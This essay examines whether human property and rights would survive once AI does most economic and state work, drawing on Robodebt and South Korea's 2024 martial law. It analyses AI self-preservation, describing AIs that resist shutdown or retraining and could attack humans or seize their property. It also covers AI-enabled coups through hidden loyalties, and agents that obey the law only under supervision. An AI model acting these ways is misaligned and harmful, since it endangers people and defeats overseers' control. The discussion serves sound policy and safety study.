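Even a blurred line does not protect humans if they own half of everything. If they own 1%, they are safe whether or not the line is blurred, because there is so little to take. People would therefore be most secure when they owned too little to have much influence.

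The threshold depends on the assumptions. If AIs could get twice as much value from human property as its owners did, seizing the 10 units would be worthwhile at any added risk below about 18%. If people fought back and destroyed 4 units of wealth, it would be worthwhile only below about 6%. AIs might also have motives other than wealth. Filan thinks early AIs would want to kill people mainly to stop them from interfering or building rival AIs, and this motive would not weaken as humans' share of wealth shrank. An AI that could defeat everyone else by itself would have nobody to fear afterwards, and Assadi accepts that his argument fails in that case. He sees a 5–10% chance of an explosion of progress in which AI rapidly improves its own software.

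Assadi doubts that AIs would naturally unite against humans. Most differences that could divide the world never lead to war, and if war did come, he sees no reason why each side would not include both humans and AIs. The exception he worries about is slavery. Slave revolts have sometimes led to massacres of free people regardless of what they had done, as when Haiti's first ruler ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804. He therefore wants to give AIs with lasting goals a right to earn wages and own property, partly to make the division between humans and AIs less sharp.

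### Idle owners and pigs

Filan questioned whether AIs would see their own position as similar to the humans'. Property rights are useful because they encourage production and settle who may use what. If humans produced nothing, AIs could take their property and keep nearly all of these benefits. An AI that still did useful work would have no reason to think its own property would be taken next.

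Assadi replied that useful AIs will become idle too. A less capable AI might save some of its wages while working alongside stronger ones. It would know that newer models will eventually replace it and leave it as idle as the humans, so it would have a reason to object when stronger AIs rob idle owners. It might refuse to work for the AIs that did so, or demand higher pay.

AIs would have this reason to defend human property only if they expected to become obsolete and cared what happened to their savings afterwards. Filan pointed out that developers would prefer AIs that never wanted to retire, and that AIs may be easier to upgrade than people. The strongest AIs might also kill weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy those computers first. His reply seems plausible for an economy in which AIs of many generations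 hold wealth. Under current law, however, no AI has savings to lose, so none has this reason to defend human property.

Filan also raised the treatment of pigs. By Assadi's reasoning, people who expect AI to overtake them should stop killing pigs, so as not to set a precedent for what the strong may do to the weak. They have not done this. Filan's impression is that vegetarians are a minority even among people who work on the risks of AI.

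One of Assadi's replies is that people cannot explain a deal to an animal. He borrows an example from Grace, who suggested that ants could clean the insides of pipes for us if we could communicate with them. Humans and AI systems can talk to each other, so they could trade. But the stronger side also has to want a deal. A farmer has no use for a deal with a pig, because he wants its body. Enslaved people could speak to their owners, and this did not give the owners a reason to bargain.

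Filan suggested that AIs might do business in ways too complicated for humans to follow, and might leave humans out as we leave out animals. Assadi answered that a man selling ice cream on a beach does not understand Amazon's corporate structure or software, yet Amazon does not take his cart. The seller is safe partly because the police would arrest anyone who took it. The example shows that owners can be secure without understanding the larger businesses around them, as long as somebody enforces the law for them. It does not show who would enforce the law for human owners if AI did the police's work.

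Assadi also replies that animals do not reciprocate. Wild pigs attack people and cattle sometimes kill them, so sparing these animals would not uphold a rule that they follow themselves. Filan answered that Assadi's argument does not rely on this kind of reciprocity. In that argument, AIs spare humans because they fear stronger AIs, regardless of how humans behave. By the same logic, humans should spare pigs because humans fear AIs, however badly pigs behave. Filan is right about this. If Assadi's argument does require humans to reciprocate, their safety depends on their good conduct, and Assadi said he would not be at all optimistic if people were attacking AIs.

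His better point was that most people have never considered how AIs might judge their treatment of pigs, whereas AIs will know from the start that newer AIs are coming. He said he might become vegetarian again. But the people who have thought about this most have mostly not changed their diets, which suggests that the fear of someday being treated the same way is a weak motive when the benefit is immediate.

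Assadi also relies on a shared legal origin, since humans and AIs would have worked together within the system of property rights for decades, whereas pigs never belonged to it. He considers the British colonization of Tasmania the clearest case of a total seizure that benefited the conquerors. The Tasmanians had far simpler technology, shared no law with the settlers and had no central authority to negotiate with. Conquerors elsewhere often left property alone. Some Indian royal houses, for example, held lands from before British rule until 1948.

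A shared legal system has failed to protect people too. German Jews had lived under the same property law as their neighbours for generations, and the Cherokee had treaties with the United States. Assadi attributes wars of extermination such as the Holocaust to irrational ideology, and Cherokee removal to racism and a lack of police to keep settlers out. Even if he is right, human property would be safe only if neither the AIs nor the people commanding them had such an ideology. He estimated the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at around 5–10% if the world followed his advice, and perhaps twice that if it did not.

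### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein also want to give AIs property rights, but for a different reason. They consider an AI that can plan, has its own goals and is roughly a match for humans in a conflict. Suppose its goals overlap by 40% with those of the company that owns it. The company would prefer an AI with 80% overlap, so it will want to shut this one down or retrain it. The AI has a reason to resist, since either would stop it from achieving its goals, and it knows that the law is entirely on the company's side.

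Salib and Goldstein argue that this puts both sides in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side and mutual attack is worth 1. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4 and leaves the opponent with 0. Each side then gains one point by attacking, whether or not its opponent attacks, so both attack and end up with 1 instead of 3.

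Threatening to punish the AI would not help much, because it already expects to be shut down. A promise never to switch it off would not be credible, because humans could break it later. A contract not to destroy each other would also be unreliable, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as one to supply computing power in exchange for a cancer treatment. For this to work, an AI would need the right to make contracts, to own what it earned and to sue anyone who wrongfully damaged its property. Salib and Goldstein think it probably would not need political rights such as the vote.

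Small contracts change the calculation because an all-out attack happens only once, whereas trade can go on indefinitely. Suppose a successful attack is worth 50 to an AI, trading with humans is worth 4 a year, and the AI values each year at 95% of the year before. Trade is then worth

4 / (1 − 0.95) = 80

and the AI prefers peace. If human contributions become half as valuable, trade is worth only 40 and the AI prefers to attack. These numbers are invented, but they show why the argument needs humans to keep offering something valuable.

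Salib and Goldstein think humans could keep selling their work for longer than many people expect, because they could specialize in less valuable tasks. As with the workhorses, though, the pay might not cover the cost of staying alive. People who owned land or power stations would still have something to sell, but an AI that won a war against humans could take it. Salib told Filan that an AI strong enough to win with few losses would not be in a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein's proposal therefore helps humans most while they are useful to AIs and could still do AIs serious harm. Assadi wants his version to work for longer, and assumes that humans might contribute only their capital.

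Letting AIs own property partly answers the Pope's concern about victims, because an AI with money could pay compensation and would have something to lose. But it is unclear why a company would spend billions building a worker that could keep its wages. Assadi suggested that companies could train AIs to hand over their earnings willingly, or that the law could give the maker a share of them.

The larger drawback is that humans would own a shrinking share of the economy. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects that AIs allowed to own capital would end up with all of it, because they would invest better than people. He adds that the AIs might then seize what humans had left while respecting each other's property, as the Crown and the landowners did to the monasteries. Assadi also expects AIs to control most property eventually, whether or not they have rights.

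### How the aristocracy lost its place

People can lose their share of an economy without anyone breaking the law, and fear of setting a precedent doesn't prevent this. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, compares humans who own the AI economy to Europe's landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of the capital, which was mainly land. Industry needed huge investments, so they seemed well placed to own industry too. Within one or two centuries they had little economic or political importance, in many countries without a revolution.

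Millidge thinks one reason is that factories and railways replaced land as the most valuable kind of capital. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could charge a tenant nearly everything it produced beyond what the tenant needed to live. He had no idea what a cotton mill on the same field would earn, so the mill owner kept what it earned beyond the rent. An investor dealing with an AI entrepreneur could be in the landlord's position, because the AI would know far more about what its project was worth.

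Spreading investments across the whole economy would help, but new fortunes often come from companies ordinary investors cannot buy into. Some of those companies fund their growth from profits and need little outside money. Millidge argues that if existing owners capture less than all of the new wealth, their share shrinks with every round of growth. If they lose 1% of it each round, they have about 37% left after a hundred rounds. He thinks they currently lose more than half.

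People can become very wealthy even as their share of capital falls. Suppose humans start with 90% of all capital and AIs with 10%, and the humans' capital grows by 10% a year while the AIs' grows by 15%. After fifty years humans own about half. After a century they own less than 10%, although their wealth has grown nearly 14,000-fold. Millidge therefore expects that people may live much better than now while their share approaches zero.

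The history of the aristocracy supports this mixed picture. The Grosvenor family owned the fields on which London built Mayfair and Belgravia, and it is still one of the richest in Britain. Most landed families did worse, but they rarely starved. However, these families lost their position to other humans, who ate the same food, obeyed the same courts and often married their children. AIs might have less in common with the human owners they displaced, who could then fare worse than the aristocrats did.

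### Taxes, prices and managers

British landowners also lost property through taxation. Parliament introduced a new estate duty in 1894 with a top rate of 8%, which had risen to 40% by 1919. The House of Lords, where the great landowners sat, had lost its power to block tax bills in 1911. A government that no longer depended on its citizens could tax human owners in the same way and spend the money on computing power. Other property owners would have little reason to panic, because governments have always collected taxes.

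Rising prices could also hurt people if AI systems outbid them for land and energy, as Duvenaud and his co-authors fear. Suppose a retired woman has an income of $40,000 a year and a house on land worth $100,000, and pays a 1% tax on the land's value. If companies building data centres bid the land up to $5 million, her tax rises from $1,000 to $50,000, which is more than her income. She could become rich by selling, but she might have to spend much of the money on another home if prices have risen elsewhere too. A neighbour who rents would face the same rise in prices without a property to sell.

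This squeeze may not come for a long time. Trammell and Patel note in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that natural resources currently earn only about 5% of world income, and that the price of a typical American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They expect land to become the main source of income only if solar panels and robot factories begin to fill the world.

Owners also depend on managers. Shareholders already know much less about a company than the people who run it, and Millidge expects the gap to widen when the managers are AIs that think faster and work in industries no human understands. Suppose a woman owns ten of the 100 shares in a company worth $1,000, so her holding is worth $100. The managers then issue another 100 shares to a friendly buyer at $5 each, half their value. The company is now worth $1,500 and each share $7.50, so her holding falls to $75 and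 her voting power halves. A court might help if she could show that the price was unfair, but she would need to understand the business to do so. Millidge thinks humans could lose practical control of companies long before they lost ownership.

### Who owns the capital now?

Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, reach almost the opposite conclusion from Millidge. They expect that the people who are richest when machines can do all the work, or their heirs, will eventually own nearly everything. At present, the more capital people accumulate, the less each addition tends to earn. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so adding hammers makes each one less valuable and workers more valuable. Robots do not need workers, so their owners could keep accumulating them without pushing up anyone's wages. The biggest winners would be rich people who saved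 most of their income and invested for the very long term.

This conclusion assumes that human owners keep their claims. Mowshowitz lists several assumptions that he thinks Trammell and Patel leave unstated, including that humans remain the main owners of capital, that they make sensible decisions when AIs can outthink them, and that others respect their claims even when they own galaxies. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared relying on such claims to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. Jan Kulveit, commenting on the essay, wrote that the human share of capital would more likely fall to roughly zero. Trammell and Patel set out to explore what one model of inequality implies, so their essay is not evidence that human ownership would last.

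Their figures on current ownership are useful whichever side is right. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% own no shares. The richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares held by American households, while the poorer half own 1%. Poorer households hold most of their wealth in their homes, which contribute nothing to building or running robots. Private companies, which most people cannot invest in, now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

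Wealth is even more unequal worldwide. The *World Inequality Report* for 2022 estimated that the poorer half of humanity owned about 2% of it. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones by combining imported machines with plentiful labour, and Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once machines need no labour. A farm worker in Malawi who owns little more than a bicycle and a phone would gain very little from a perfect guarantee of keeping them.

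Most people, then, could live off capital only if someone else shared it with them. Trammell and Patel recommend heavy taxes on large fortunes and inheritances, with payments to people who inherit little. They think these taxes would be easier to justify than taxes on wages, because the rich would no longer work for their income. But the taxes would be harder to collect, since a factory that needed no workers could move almost anywhere, perhaps even into space. Countries would have to agree on a common tax, and each would be tempted to attract investment by setting a lower rate.

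Trammell and Patel also suggest that people nobody needed could still demand a share if they could cause enough destruction. Kulveit replied that weapons such as engineered diseases threaten humans more than they threaten a state run by machines. He added that if such threats did work, the state would have a reason to want fewer people.

Alaska already pays its residents an income from shared capital. The state invests part of its oil revenue in a fund and has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend, leaving each recipient with $1,022. A state senator sued, but Alaska's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that residents had no right to the money unless the legislature approved it and the governor did not veto it. Voters could still respond, and in 2018 they elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to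 restore the full dividend, but the legislature has mostly refused to fund it.

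## Who would enforce human rights if AI did the work of the state?

The Alaskan senator who sued over the halved dividend lost, but judges heard his case, and officials would have had to send out the money if he had won. A right is worth little unless people are willing to do this work. AI could take over much of it, which might make rights easier to enforce or might let whoever controls the AI decide whether to enforce them.

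### From a right on paper to a remedy

In England, a widow of 78 might stop receiving her state pension because an official entered the wrong date in her record, or a hen might be kept in a cage with more birds than the law allows. To correct either wrong, people have to notice it, complain, investigate, judge the case and carry out the judgment.

A widow whose pension has not arrived can phone the pensions office. If that fails, she can write to her member of parliament or appeal to a tribunal for free. An official has to reconsider her case and give her a decision. If the tribunal agrees with her, the department pays what it owes.

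The hen may be in distress, but she does not know about the legal limit. A farm worker could count the birds and report his employer, at some risk to his job. Otherwise she has to wait for an inspector, and officials visit fewer than 3% of farms a year. If a prosecutor takes the farmer to court, the hen is not a party to the case and gets no compensation. Farms usually slaughter laying hens at about eighteen months, so she will probably be dead before the court rules.

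| Step | Pensioner | Hen | Needs a willing official? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | She checks her bank account | A worker or inspector counts the birds | Not for the pensioner; usually for the hen |
| Complaining | She phones, writes or appeals | Somebody else reports the farm | No |
| Investigation | An official has to review her case | An inspector may choose to visit | Yes |
| Judgment | A tribunal rules on her claim | A court may try the farmer | Yes |
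| Execution | The department pays her | Officials collect a fine or remove the birds | Yes |

A widow can notice that her rights have been violated and complain, but a hen cannot. Both depend on officials to act, although officials owe the widow an answer. Even a favorable judgment can go unenforced, as happened to the Cherokee after the Supreme Court decided *Worcester v. Georgia*.

### Soldiers who refused

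Officials can also protect people's rights by refusing bad orders. Late on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television. A military decree banned political activity, including the National Assembly's, and put the press under military control. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it, so Yoon needed to prevent a vote. Soldiers arrived by helicopter and broke windows to get into the building, while lawmakers climbed over the fence. At about one in the morning, the 190 members present, out of 300, voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it before dawn.

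The soldiers could probably have stopped the vote. Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon had phoned and ordered him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out, and that he had not obeyed. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that he had received a similar order and had told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the citizens who had resisted and the half-heartedness of the soldiers and police. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection.

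Arresting Yoon had also depended on people's cooperation. In January 2025 his guards formed a human wall and turned back investigators who had a warrant. Twelve days later most of the guards stood aside, and investigators arrested him.

Refusal is not a reliable safeguard. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. His superiors jailed him, and the army went in without him. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in occupied Poland offered to excuse any man who did not want to help shoot the Jews of Józefów. The historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted the offer at once. Refusal worked in Seoul partly because many soldiers hesitated together, in front of crowds and television cameras, and had reason to think they might be prosecuted.

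*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove even this unreliable safeguard. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems built to be loyal to him personally. Somebody at an AI company could give its systems a hidden loyalty, which would remain when the army bought them. A small group with sole access to the most capable AI could also use it to plan a coup. The paper notes that some past coups needed only a few battalions, so a ruler would not have to automate a whole army first.

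Kulveit and colleagues describe another limit on governments. A government cannot do too much harm to the population from which it recruits its soldiers and police, because they may overthrow it or stand by while others do. That limit could disappear if machines replaced them, since machines have no families among the people they would be used against.

However, an AI system would not necessarily obey a would-be dictator. Its developers could train it to refuse orders that Colonel Cho might have followed in other circumstances. Davidson and his co-authors recommend building systems that will not assist a coup, having outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest AI so that they can watch one another.

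### Robodebt

Rights can also fail without a coup, when a government automates officials' routine work. Australia's Robodebt scheme is an unusually well-documented example, though it used simple arithmetic, not AI. Between 2015 and 2019 the welfare department compared the income benefit recipients had reported with their tax records. By law, a person's benefit depended on what she earned in each fortnight. The tax records gave only a total for a longer period, so the software divided that total evenly across the fortnights.

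Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, claimed benefits for the second half and truthfully reported no income. If the software spread her pay evenly over all 26 fortnights, she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. She would then have to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips several years old. If she did not, the department would record a debt, which it could take from her later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that some people could not answer the letters because of disability or distress. The department was supposed to treat vulnerable people differently, but the vulnerability markers on their files often lapsed.

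The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

Officials had known about the legal problem from the start. Justin Greggery, a barrister who assisted the later public inquiry, traces the paperwork in *Justice for Robodebt* (2023). In 2014 government lawyers advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document stating that the plan needed new legislation. Within a week, officials had drafted a cabinet proposal stating that no new legislation was needed.

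Many people then tried to stop the scheme. By early 2017 newspapers were reporting many complaints about false debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, had begun an inquiry. Colleen Taylor, who worked on these debts, emailed the head of her department explaining what was wrong. Unlike Colonel Cho's objection, hers had no effect, because the department could go on sending letters without her.

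People also won appeals. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, tribunal members found in 431 cases that averaged income did not prove the debt, though they accepted averaging in 114 others. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the department generally did not take its defeats to a higher court, where a judge could have settled the question for everyone.

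The legal challenge that ended the scheme began in 2019, when a university student disputed her debt with a lawyer from Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded service. The department reduced her debt to zero, which threatened to end the case without a ruling. A second woman, Deanna Amato, continued the challenge, and in November 2019 the government conceded that it had no lawful basis for her debt. HRCareer's *Audit reveals robodebt tail* reports that the department kept collecting doubtful debts for some months afterwards.

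A law firm then brought a class action on a no-win, no-fee basis. In June 2021 the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement under which the government would pay A$112 million on top of refunds. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge called the scheme a "shameful chapter" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known it was unlawful. A new government, elected in 2022, appointed a royal commission, an inquiry with power to demand documents. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal".

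The documents it uncovered allowed the victims to reopen their case and allege deliberate or reckless wrongdoing. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million. Most people who repaid money can choose a fixed A$1,750 or an individual assessment, and the last payments are due in July 2028. The government had expected to save A$1.7 billion from the package of measures that included Robodebt. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS.

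Humans, not AI, are to blame for Robodebt, because they designed it and ignored the advice against it. If a minister had ordered staff to average people's income by hand, each clerk would have had to send out the false debts personally, and the department could not have found enough clerks to do it on the same scale. Automation let a few people at the top break the law hundreds of thousands of times without asking for anyone else's cooperation.

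### AI in public offices and the right to a human

Governments now use AI for work that requires more judgment than Robodebt did. Since January 2026 Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, has paid technology companies in six states to help decide whether certain treatments are necessary. The companies use AI and receive a share of the money they save. A human clinician has to approve any refusal.

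Courts mostly use AI for reading and drafting. In 2025 a British tax judge, Christopher McNall, disclosed that he had used it to summarize documents, and said that the decision was his own. Two American federal judges withdrew rulings the same year because their staff had used AI to write drafts that contained serious errors. The American Arbitration Association, a private body, went further in November 2025 by introducing an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only on paper. A human reviews the result.

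Police forces use AI to write reports and recognize faces. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams after facial recognition software matched him to a blurry video. He was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described, and his phone showed he had been miles away. He spent two days in jail before a lawyer could start to correct the mistake. California has since required officers to disclose when AI has drafted a report and to sign the report themselves.

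European law gives people the most general right to a human decision. Under the EU's data protection rules, an organization normally may not let software alone make a decision that seriously affects someone. There are exceptions, such as when a national law permits the decision, but that law must provide safeguards. Britain loosened its version of the rule in 2025 but kept the right to contest a decision and have a human review it. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of systems used in benefits, policing and courts. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it, possibly until December 2027.

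The United States has no equivalent general rule, though its Constitution often entitles people to a hearing before they lose a benefit they live on. In Australia, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving anyone affected by an automated decision a clear way to seek review, publishing the algorithms so that independent experts could test them, and having a body audit them. It also asked the government to consider the part legal aid had played when deciding how to fund legal aid.

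A right to human review does little if the human only signs what the machine has produced. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In 2022 the scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking that such policies expect. Reviewers need time, information and permission to disagree, and an office that adopts AI to save money has a reason to cut all three.

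### Could AI enforce rights better than people do?

Human officials have a poor record too. In 2021 Britain's National Audit Office reported that the pensions department had underpaid about 134,000 pensioners, mostly women, by a total of more than £1 billion. Some of the mistakes dated to 1985. The rules were complicated, staff had applied them by hand, and most of the women did not know they were owed money. Software that compared marriage and pension records could have found many of them within days. It would have matched records much as Robodebt did, but to find people the government owed money.

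AI could help even more with complaints. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in 2022 that poor Americans got too little legal help, or none, for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer could ask an AI system whether her eviction notice is valid and have it draft her reply. Robodebt might have ended years sooner if every recipient had been able to use AI to check and dispute their debt notice.

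Automated judgments could also be more consistent. Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found in 2007 that one immigration judge in Miami had granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants while another in the same building had granted it to 88%. An AI judge could apply the same standard to every applicant, but if that standard were wrong, no applicant could hope for a kinder judge.

Animals might gain most from automatic monitoring, because they can't complain. In 2022 Axiu Mao and colleagues trained software to recognize chickens' distress calls in farm recordings with 97% accuracy. Cameras could count the birds in the overcrowded cage every hour and send the number to an inspector, for much less than it costs to visit the farm.

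AI monitoring would improve the enforcement of animal welfare law only if governments wanted the information. Cameras in slaughterhouses could record every docked pig's tail, but EU officials already know that farms widely ignore the ban on routine docking, and they have not stopped the practice. Hardly any welfare standards apply in American broiler sheds, so even perfect monitoring would reveal very few violations there. Farmers would also own the cameras, and might use them only to identify birds that were growing too slowly.

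Easier enforcement therefore helps most where a good rule exists and officials are willing but overworked. It helps less when a government wants to avoid paying people, since it can use AI to contest their claims as easily as they can use AI to make them.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safeguard for governments that rely on AI. It concerns AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. The paper calls an agent a "henchman" if it is loyal to its user and obeys the law only when breaking it would get the user into trouble. A human official who receives an illegal order has to worry about being imprisoned or sued. A henchman would have no such worry, and it would never testify against its user in exchange for a lighter sentence.

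Their example is a prison warden who wants to punish a prisoner for being rude. She forges a doctor's note that stops his medicine, and he loses part of his sight. Under American law he can sue the warden personally, and the state will usually pay the damages. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, he could not sue it, because it is not a "person" under the relevant statute. He also could not sue the state, which is immune, or the medical staff, whom the AI had deceived. He would still have a constitutional right to treatment, but no way to enforce it.

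O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights, the reverse of an infant, who has rights but no duties. Developers would have to design agents that refuse to break important laws, such as core criminal and constitutional law, even when users tell them to. Before using agents for sensitive government work, an agency would have to show that they follow the law. The agents would not have to obey every minor regulation, and could sometimes act when the law was unclear.

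The proposal is easier to enact as law than to build into an AI system. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that the law can place duties on something that is not a full legal person, but warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent might behave lawfully during testing and break the law once supervision weakened. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that no one yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably obey any set of rules.

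Even an AI agent that followed the law perfectly would protect people only as long as the law did. In Virginia in 1927, it would have arranged Carrie Buck's sterilization, which the Supreme Court had approved. In Germany in 1941, it would have transferred deported Jews' property to the state under the Eleventh Decree. If it managed a broiler shed in Georgia today, it could treat the birds however farmers usually do. Most human officials also obeyed such laws, but not all did. In 1851, a crowd in a Boston courtroom rescued Shadrach Minkins, who had escaped from slavery. The government prosecuted several rescuers, but juries convicted none of them.

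O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law to the wishes of whoever uses the AI or the values of the company that made it, arguing that the law has more legitimacy in a democracy. Under their proposal, a ruler who wanted to take away people's rights would also have to change the law first, in public, which takes time and usually needs a legislature. Yoon could not have changed the law, because his opponents controlled the Assembly.

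Somebody still has to decide what the law is. South Korea's president may declare martial law in a war or a similar national emergency, and Yoon insisted he had acted legally. An AI commander would have had to judge that claim within minutes, months before the Constitutional Court ruled on it. If it had given the president the benefit of the doubt, its respect for the law would have helped him. Blocking the Assembly's vote was more plainly illegal, so a law-following AI would have been most useful when Yoon ordered his officers to drag the lawmakers out.

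### Votes and the people who carry them out

The 190 lawmakers in Seoul could end martial law with a vote because soldiers accepted the result. If the soldiers had been machines that obeyed only the president, the lawmakers would still have had the constitutional power to end martial law, but no way to enforce their vote.

Voters could lose influence even if nobody disobeyed them. Kulveit and colleagues think a state run by AI could become too complex for ordinary oversight, because people might need other AI systems to explain an AI system's decisions. Suppose voters elect a parliament whose members promised to raise pensions by a tenth. The ministry's AI wrongly forecasts that the increase would bankrupt the pension fund. Members ask for a second opinion, but their own AI adviser runs on the same model and makes the same mistake. They drop the promise, although everyone involved has followed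 the law.

Elected politicians have always depended on experts whose work they cannot fully check. Australia's cabinet approved Robodebt based on a document that wrongly said the law did not need to change. So some loss of control is normal, and people can often reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI does not by itself disempower people, as long as they can still make the important decisions, replace the systems and revise the arrangement. They also warn that institutions that share the same models could fail together.

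For the parliament that promised pensions, this means being able to consult an AI system from a different developer, dismiss the first supplier, and keep paying pensions in the meantime. It would need some officials who still knew how to calculate a pension. They would cost money every year and might seem to do nothing useful, so a government looking for savings would be tempted to lay them off.

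Australia could still correct Robodebt in this way. After the 2022 election, the new government appointed Catherine Holmes, a retired chief justice, to run the royal commission. Government bodies and witnesses handed over more than 900,000 documents, and Holmes and her staff worked through them in under a year. They could follow what had gone wrong because the scheme simply divided a person's income by the number of fortnights, and because the officials who had approved it could answer questions.
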